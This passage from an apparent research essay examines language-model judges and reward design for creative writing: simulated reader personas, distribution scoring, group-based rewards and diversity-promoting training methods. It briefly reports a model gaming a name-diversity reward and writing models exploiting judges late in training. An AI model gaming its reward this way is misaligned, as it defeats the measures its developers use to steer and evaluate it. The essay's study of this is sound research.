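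Judges could explain the similarity between models that Jiang and colleagues measured, but so could shared training text. Their paper suggests shared data pipelines and contamination with AI-written text as possible causes, and neither requires a judge. Hamilton and Mimno's four models all write about lighthouses, even though they come from four developers that probably use different judges internally.

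Judges also filter training data, for example by choosing the preferred answer in each pair. In OLMo 3's data, 13.8% of the 341 stories from UltraFeedback contained one of the 11 words, compared with 2.6% of the stories derived from WildChat, a collection of real conversations with chatbots. GPT-4 labeled UltraFeedback, so the difference could reflect its taste. The difference could also reflect what people asked for, since much of the fiction in the post-training data is fan fiction, which comes with its own names and settings. Some of the highest rates were in data meant to teach models to follow detailed instructions, where literary taste should matter little.

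Imitating other models and learning from human preferences can both produce the sameness, so judges are not needed to explain it. Judges probably add to it wherever they choose the training data or supply the reward for fiction, but none of these studies isolates that contribution. The cleanest way to measure it would be to have people and a judge label the same pairs of stories, train one copy of a model on each set of labels, and count the lighthouses in each copy's stories. The similar figures for HelpSteer2 and UltraFeedback suggest that the copy trained on human labels would still write about quite a few lighthouses.

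## Can a judge stand for more than one kind of reader?

Replacing a judge's labels with human labels would still produce one ranking for all readers. Panels of judges, evolving penalties and disguised authorship can correct some of a judge's errors, but they would also produce a single ranking. Serving readers who want different things requires either more information about the reader or a reward that combines readers' preferences differently.

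### Judges with a reader's profile

The easiest way to make a judge stand for a different kind of reader is to change the prompt. *The Missing Coefficients* (2026), a paper on personalizing models, asks a judge to play the fiction editor of a literary magazine and choose between two stories. The editor values restraint and "endings that trust the reader", marks down clichés and melodrama, and prefers a story with little action that leaves things implied to a brisk, neatly resolved one. This character description is effectively a rubric. It may well change the judge's taste, but the new taste comes from whoever wrote the description.

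A shorter description of a reader leaves more for the model to fill in. *Multiperspectivity as a Resource for Narrative Similarity Prediction* (2026) asks models how alike two narratives are. Its personas include a literary critic and a computer scientist who doesn't "care much for literature", a description that is close to a stereotype before the model adds anything.

Surveys provide the best measurements of whether simulated people differ from one another the way real people do. Suchecki and Florès (2026), in *Answering the persona, not the person*, gave two models the attributes of 14,000 respondents to the European Social Survey, one respondent at a time. They had the models answer 15 attitude questions as each person and compared the answers with that person's own.

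| Measure | Real people | Gemini 2.5 Flash | GPT-5-mini |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correlation with the typical answer for the profile | 0.44 | 0.59 | 0.55 |
| Correlation with the matched person's answer | – | 0.28 | 0.26 |
| Variance due to the profile (total human variance = 1) | 0.19 | 0.62 | 0.47 |
| Effective number of dimensions in the answers | 9.7 | 5.0 | 5.3 |

The simulated respondents were closer to the typical person with their profile than real people with that profile were, so each was an average reader of a smaller group. They were also stereotyped, since the profile accounted for 2.4 to 3.2 times as much variation in their answers as in real people's answers.

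The 0.44 in the first row is roughly the highest correlation with individuals that any prediction from these profiles could reach, and the models reached about 60% of it. The profiles leave out most of what distinguishes one person from another. Running the same prompt again doesn't reproduce those differences, because the variation between runs was only 12% of the variation between people that the profiles leave unexplained.

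A check of the overall spread could miss this problem. Judging by the figures, Gemini's answers had nearly 90% of the variance of people's answers. But about 70% of Gemini's variance came from differences between profiles, compared with 19% for people.

These results concern attitudes to immigration and religion, not taste in fiction, and both models are small. However, *Assessing the Reliability of Persona-Conditioned LLMs as Synthetic Survey Respondents* (2026) cites a similar finding by Hu and Collier that persona variables explained little of the variance in subjective judgments of text. Simulated readers may also be too polite to say that they hate both stories, as real readers sometimes do. *Distorted Perspectives of LLM-Simulated Preferences* (2026) found that simulated people comparing designs never openly said they disliked every option.

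### Judges with a reader's history

What someone has read and liked should predict their taste better than their age or job does. *PREFINE* (2025), which presents a method for writing personalized stories, cites Wang and colleagues (2024), who found that judges given a user's history could partly predict that user's preferences. The choice of judge still matters. In *PREFINE*'s own check, two judges differed by 5.6 percentage points on how often one method beat its main rival (90% interval 2.3 to 8.9).

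In *StoryLens*, Cui, Mei and colleagues (2026) built a reward model that takes a reader profile p and a text y and returns a score f(p, y). They trained it with the Bradley-Terry loss, but the same text can score high for one reader and low for another. The profiles cover plot, characters, language, setting and theme, and they start from the Goodreads reviews of 780 real readers.

But those readers never ranked the texts. Gemini 3.1 Pro turned their reviews into profiles and then rewrote chapters of novels to suit each profile. The training pairs rank the rewrites by how well they fit the profile, and ten annotators checked a sample of the rankings, with 81% agreement. The reward model therefore learned to match a text to a description of a reader, which doesn't show that the reader would enjoy the text.

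A pilot study with ten people and eight books came closer to answering this question. Average satisfaction was 3.43 for the original passages, 3.51 after a change of style and 4.27 after the model also added detail to scenes and characters. That is a large gain, but it could come from the extra detail itself rather than from tailoring it to each reader. A fairer test would also give each person a version enriched for somebody else.

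In *Curiosity-Driven LLM-as-a-judge for Personalized Creative Judgment*, Bannihatti Kumar, Goyal and colleagues (2025) used real expert verdicts on 48 stories, with yes-or-no answers from three experts to five questions about originality and flexibility. Their best small judge had a correlation of 0.61 with the experts' verdicts, compared with 0.24 for GPT-5 when given one example of the expert's judgments.

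This result probably overstates how well the method works. The method relies on a "curiosity score", which measures how far the judge's verdict moves once it reads the expert's explanation. An explanation usually reveals the expert's verdict, and the formula seems to require an explanation even for the test stories. A judge of the same size that received only the story, the question and the expert's ID number had a chance-corrected agreement of 0.17 with the experts, compared with 0.43 for the full method. The ID numbers run only from 1 to 3, but Marco and colleagues count seven readers in the same dataset, so each "expert" may be several people.

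### Predicting how readers will split

A judge that knows nothing about the reader can still predict how spread out the ratings will be. Four readers rated story B 10 and six rated it 4, for a mean of 6.4. A story that four readers rated 7 and six rated 6 would have the same mean, but no reader would love or hate it.

To train or test a judge on whole distributions, we need a score that is best when the prediction is true. One option is the ranked probability score. Let F(k) be the predicted share of readers who rate the story k or lower. For a reader who gives it the rating u,

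score = Σ (F(k) − 1[u ≤ k])², summed over k = 1 to 9,

where 1[u ≤ k] is 1 if the rating is k or lower and 0 otherwise. Lower scores are better. If G(k) is the true share, the average score over all readers is

Σ (F(k) − G(k))² + Σ G(k) × (1 − G(k)).

Only the first sum depends on the prediction, and it is zero when F and G are equal. The squared error of a single score splits the same way.

| Prediction | Average score, split audience | Average score, lukewarm audience |
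|---|---|---|
| 60% give a 4 and 40% give a 10 | 1.44 | 1.44 |
| 60% give a 6 and 40% give a 7 | 2.64 | 0.24 |

The comparison to make is within each column. The correct prediction wins in both, though its score is worse for the split audience because those readers really do disagree. (The two scores of 1.44 are equal by coincidence.)

Researchers also use simpler measures, such as the Kolmogorov-Smirnov distance, which is the largest gap between two cumulative distributions. For the two audiences it is 0.6, because 60% of the split audience and none of the lukewarm audience gave a rating of 5 or lower. Suchecki and Florès cite a study of 57 surveys about personal-care products in which simulated and real ratings had a similarity above 0.85 on this measure. If similarity means one minus the distance, our two audiences have a similarity of 0.4.

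In that study, the model wrote an opinion in its own words, and the researchers converted it into a distribution by comparing it with reference statements. Polling many simulated individuals seems to work worse. In *What Would GPT Click* (2026), a study of where people click on a screen, simulated individuals with different personas together chose an average of 1.16 different options, so nearly all of them clicked on the same thing. A single prompt representing the whole population came closer to the real distribution, though it had problems too.

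Data from *LitArc-Bench* (Su, Wei and colleagues, 2026) show why closeness to the mean is a weak test for literature. In that study, 81 adults rated their emotional response at seven points in short Chinese-language excerpts, with about 11 readers for each of 39 texts. For emotional intensity, a typical reader's ratings over the course of an excerpt correlated at only 0.27 with the average of the other readers' ratings. A formula that ignored the text and used only the position in the excerpt reached 0.47.

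The three language models that Su and colleagues tested did better than such formulas in several ways. For instance, when readers' mood moved strongly against the usual pattern, the models got the direction right 69% to 76% of the time. But Su and colleagues caution that a model can fail to reproduce the range of readers' responses even when it is closer to the group's mean than a typical reader is.

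Checking a predicted range takes many readers per story. If 40% of all readers love a story, the share who love it in a sample of 11 has a standard error of about 15 points, so the story is hard to tell apart from one that 20% love. With 100 readers, the standard error falls to about 5 points.

### Rewarding the best-served group

Even with a perfect forecast, someone has to decide how much four delighted readers count against six bored ones before choosing which story should get the higher reward. The table adds two stories to A and B.

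| Story | Rating from each of four readers | Rating from each of the other six | Mean | Best-served group |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 7 | 7 | 7.0 | 7 |
| B | 10 | 4 | 6.4 | 10 |
| C | 3 | 9 | 6.6 | 9 |
| D | 10 | 1 | 4.6 | 10 |

A reward for the mean favors A, the story that everyone finds decent. A reward for the best-served group puts A last and B first, tied with D for now. But if training rewards each story separately, the model will learn to write only stories like B, which replaces one narrow taste with another and leaves six of the ten readers worse off than before.

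The reward should therefore depend on the whole set of stories. If every reader gets their favorite from a set S, its value is

V(S) = (1/n) × Σ max u_i(x), with the maximum over the stories x in S.

A alone is worth 7, A and B together are worth 8.2, and B and C together are worth 9.4. The best pair leaves out A, the story with the highest mean. But this works only if readers can find the right story. If the developer gives each reader B or C at random, the average rating is 6.5, lower than the 7 from giving everyone A.

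The readers in each group also have to judge writing in similar ways. Marco and colleagues cite work by Bizzoni and colleagues suggesting that readers with a shared social or professional background judge literary quality fairly consistently. The two groups that Marco and colleagues found, one mostly lay readers and the other mostly critics and professional writers, would be a natural place to start, but the researchers did not train a writing model for either.

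Taking the highest score also rewards noise. If five groups would all give a story a 6, and the judge's estimate for each group is off by about one point in a random direction, the highest of the five estimates averages 7.2, which beats story A. Training would then favor stories that the judge overrates. Adding groups makes this worse, and with enough tiny groups, almost any story is some group's favorite.

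Story D shows another drawback. Suppose it delights four readers by insulting the other six. The best-served group gives it a 10, the same as B. Averaging the two rewards in the table doesn't fully solve the problem, because D would still score 7.3, above A's 7. Requiring a minimum rating of 3 from every group would exclude D and keep B and C, but it would exclude a good satire too if its targets rated it below 3.

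### Rewarding variety

A developer can instead reward stories for being different and leave the readers out. Chung, Padmakumar and colleagues (2025), in *Modifying Large Language Model Post-Training for Diverse Creative Writing*, changed preference training in this way. For a preferred story w and a rejected story l, their main method minimizes

−δ × log σ( β log(π(w)/π₀(w)) − β log(π(l)/π₀(l)) ),

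where π is the model in training and π₀ is the starting model. Without δ, this is direct preference optimization (DPO), a standard method that trains on pairs without a separate reward model. The weight δ measures how far the preferred story is from the other stories for the same prompt, in meaning, style or both. Chung and colleagues scale it so that the most typical story gets 0 and the average is 1. A popular but conventional story may therefore teach the model nothing.

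Researchers trained two small models on stories from r/WritingPrompts, using upvotes to decide which stories were preferred. Their best model, based on Llama-3.1-8B, came close to the human stories in semantic diversity. Its quality score was only slightly below GPT-4o's when GPT-4o was prompted for variety, but the score came from a reward model that predicts upvotes. The quality score dropped when training used at most four stories per prompt. Setting a minimum weight of 0.1 fixed this but reduced diversity somewhat.

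Five of the paper's authors then compared sets of four stories without knowing which model had written each set. They read summaries, which can hide bad prose. They judged the new model's set more diverse than GPT-4o's in every case, and said it contained the best story in 68% of cases, against 24% for GPT-4o. They also preferred the new model to ordinary DPO, by 62% to 26% on diversity and 50% to 34% on the best story, though the second difference was not statistically significant.

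In October 2026, *Improving Diversity in LLM Short Story Generation* retested Chung and colleagues' method on full stories. Three raters gave the method's stories 1.79 out of 5 for quality, and only 1.7% of the stories were complete. The comparison put the method at a disadvantage, because the retest cut stories off at 700 tokens and only the rival method was rewarded for finishing within that limit. Still, stories that rate well as summaries evidently may not rate well when read in full.

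The rival method, DivLM, starts with extra pretraining on 150 books, then uses reinforcement learning on groups of ten stories per prompt. A language-model judge assigns each story one of nine genres, three styles and three tones. A story scores higher if the labels in its group are evenly spread. In a group with eight somber stories, one humorous and one neutral, the humorous story gets 0.67 for tone and each somber one gets 0.33. If the name of a story's only named character also appears in four of the other nine stories, its score for names is (1 − 4/9)⁵ ≈ 0.05.

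The model receives this diversity reward only if its story meets at least two of three conditions: it follows the prompt, it reaches an ending, and it contains no comments from the model outside the story. Malformed text gets a penalty. The researchers also had to stop the model from gaming the reward for names. An early version of that reward raised the number of different names in ten stories from 28 to 62.

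| Llama-3.1-8B | Original | DivLM | Chung and colleagues' method | DQO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average on automatic quality checks | 0.92 | 0.99 | 0.53 | 0.98 |
| Share of genres covered by ten stories | 0.21 | 0.38 | 0.34 | 0.23 |
| Average distance in meaning | 0.125 | 0.226 | 0.236 | 0.135 |
| Human rating, quality (1–5) | – | 4.02 | 1.79 | 4.01 |
| Human rating, diversity (1–5) | – | 3.87 | 2.95 | 2.82 |

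*Post-training Large Language Models for Diverse High-Quality Responses* (Chen, Chakraborty and colleagues, 2026) presents DQO, a method that rewards a set of answers for quality and for the determinant of their similarity matrix, which measures how much space the answers' embeddings span. Two answers with a similarity of 0.8 have a determinant of 1 − 0.8² = 0.36, and two identical answers have a determinant of zero. In this test, DQO barely changed the variety of the model's output.

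DivLM clearly increased variety. Its stories for the same prompt differed in meaning 76% as much as human stories did, up from 42% for the original model. Ten stories covered about 3.4 genres instead of 1.9. Raising the original model's sampling temperature increased variety much less. The human raters did not see the original model's stories, though, so the increase over the original was measured only automatically. The judge that assigned the labels was reasonably reliable. It agreed with people on genre, tone and style 85% of the time, about as often as they agreed with one another.

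Models become more varied in the ways the reward measures. A model rewarded only for distance in meaning wrote stories as far apart as DivLM's, but their mix of styles was less even than the original model's. *Rethinking Post-training Diversity Collapse* likewise found that emotional arcs and types of opening still converged after training meant to preserve diversity.

Increasing variety may also lower quality somewhat. In *Creative Priming* (2026), one method raised a diversity score from 12 to 26, while quality fell from 90.5 to 87.5. Another method, DARLING, reached the highest quality in the comparison, 93.6, but its diversity score fell slightly, to 11.7.

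Even a highly varied set of stories can reflect a single taste. DivLM's check for completeness requires a clear beginning, development and resolution, but the literary editor in *The Missing Coefficients* prefers stories that aren't neatly resolved. A model could write a comedy, a romance and a horror story with different names and tones, and still disappoint that editor by resolving all three neatly.

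The same problem affects how researchers measure variety. *Evaluating the Diversity and Quality of LLM Generated Content* (2025) measures diversity only among outputs that a judge rates as good enough. By this measure, post-trained models are more diverse than models that have only been pretrained, though they tend to be less diverse when all outputs are counted. Ignoring gibberish is sensible, but if the judge undervalues a kind of story, that kind drops out of the count unnoticed.

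### Where human readers are needed

People can't supply the reward for every story. A language-model judge costs about $0.001 to $0.015 per comparison of ordinary assistant answers, according to *Judging the Judges* (Soumik, 2026). At those prices, scoring the 51,200 texts in the *RARE* experiment would cost between $50 and $770. Having one person score each text, at five minutes per text, would take almost 4,300 hours.

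Good human labels also take preparation. Chen and colleagues, who tested judges on long texts, report that the 11 annotators behind WritingPreferenceBench each spent eight hours on calibration before scoring began, 88 hours in total. The readers in *LitArc-Bench* spent roughly 36 hours on excerpts of about 750 Chinese characters, but the reliability of their average ratings was only 0.53 for how positive they felt and 0.26 for intensity, where 1 is perfect.

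A small check can still detect a large bias. Soumik showed judges pairs of answers with the same content, one in plain prose and one with headings and lists. On 30 of these pairs, two people preferred the formatted version 57% of the time on average, while four of the five judges preferred it 73% to 97% of the time.

Human readers are most useful where a judge has no independent evidence. Researchers need human ratings to establish which groups of readers exist and how much their ratings differ, because simulated readers exaggerate the differences between groups and lose most of the differences within them. Human readers should also read new stories late in training, when a writing model has had time to exploit the judge, and some should read whole sets of stories to check for repeated endings.

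Comparing two writing models on 200 pairs of stories gives a win rate with a standard error of about 3.5 percentage points. Reading those 400 stories takes 33 hours at five minutes each. Each group of readers needs its own 200 pairs, because a pooled win rate of 50% could mean that everyone finds the models equally good, or that lay readers choose one model 80% of the time and critics choose it 20%.
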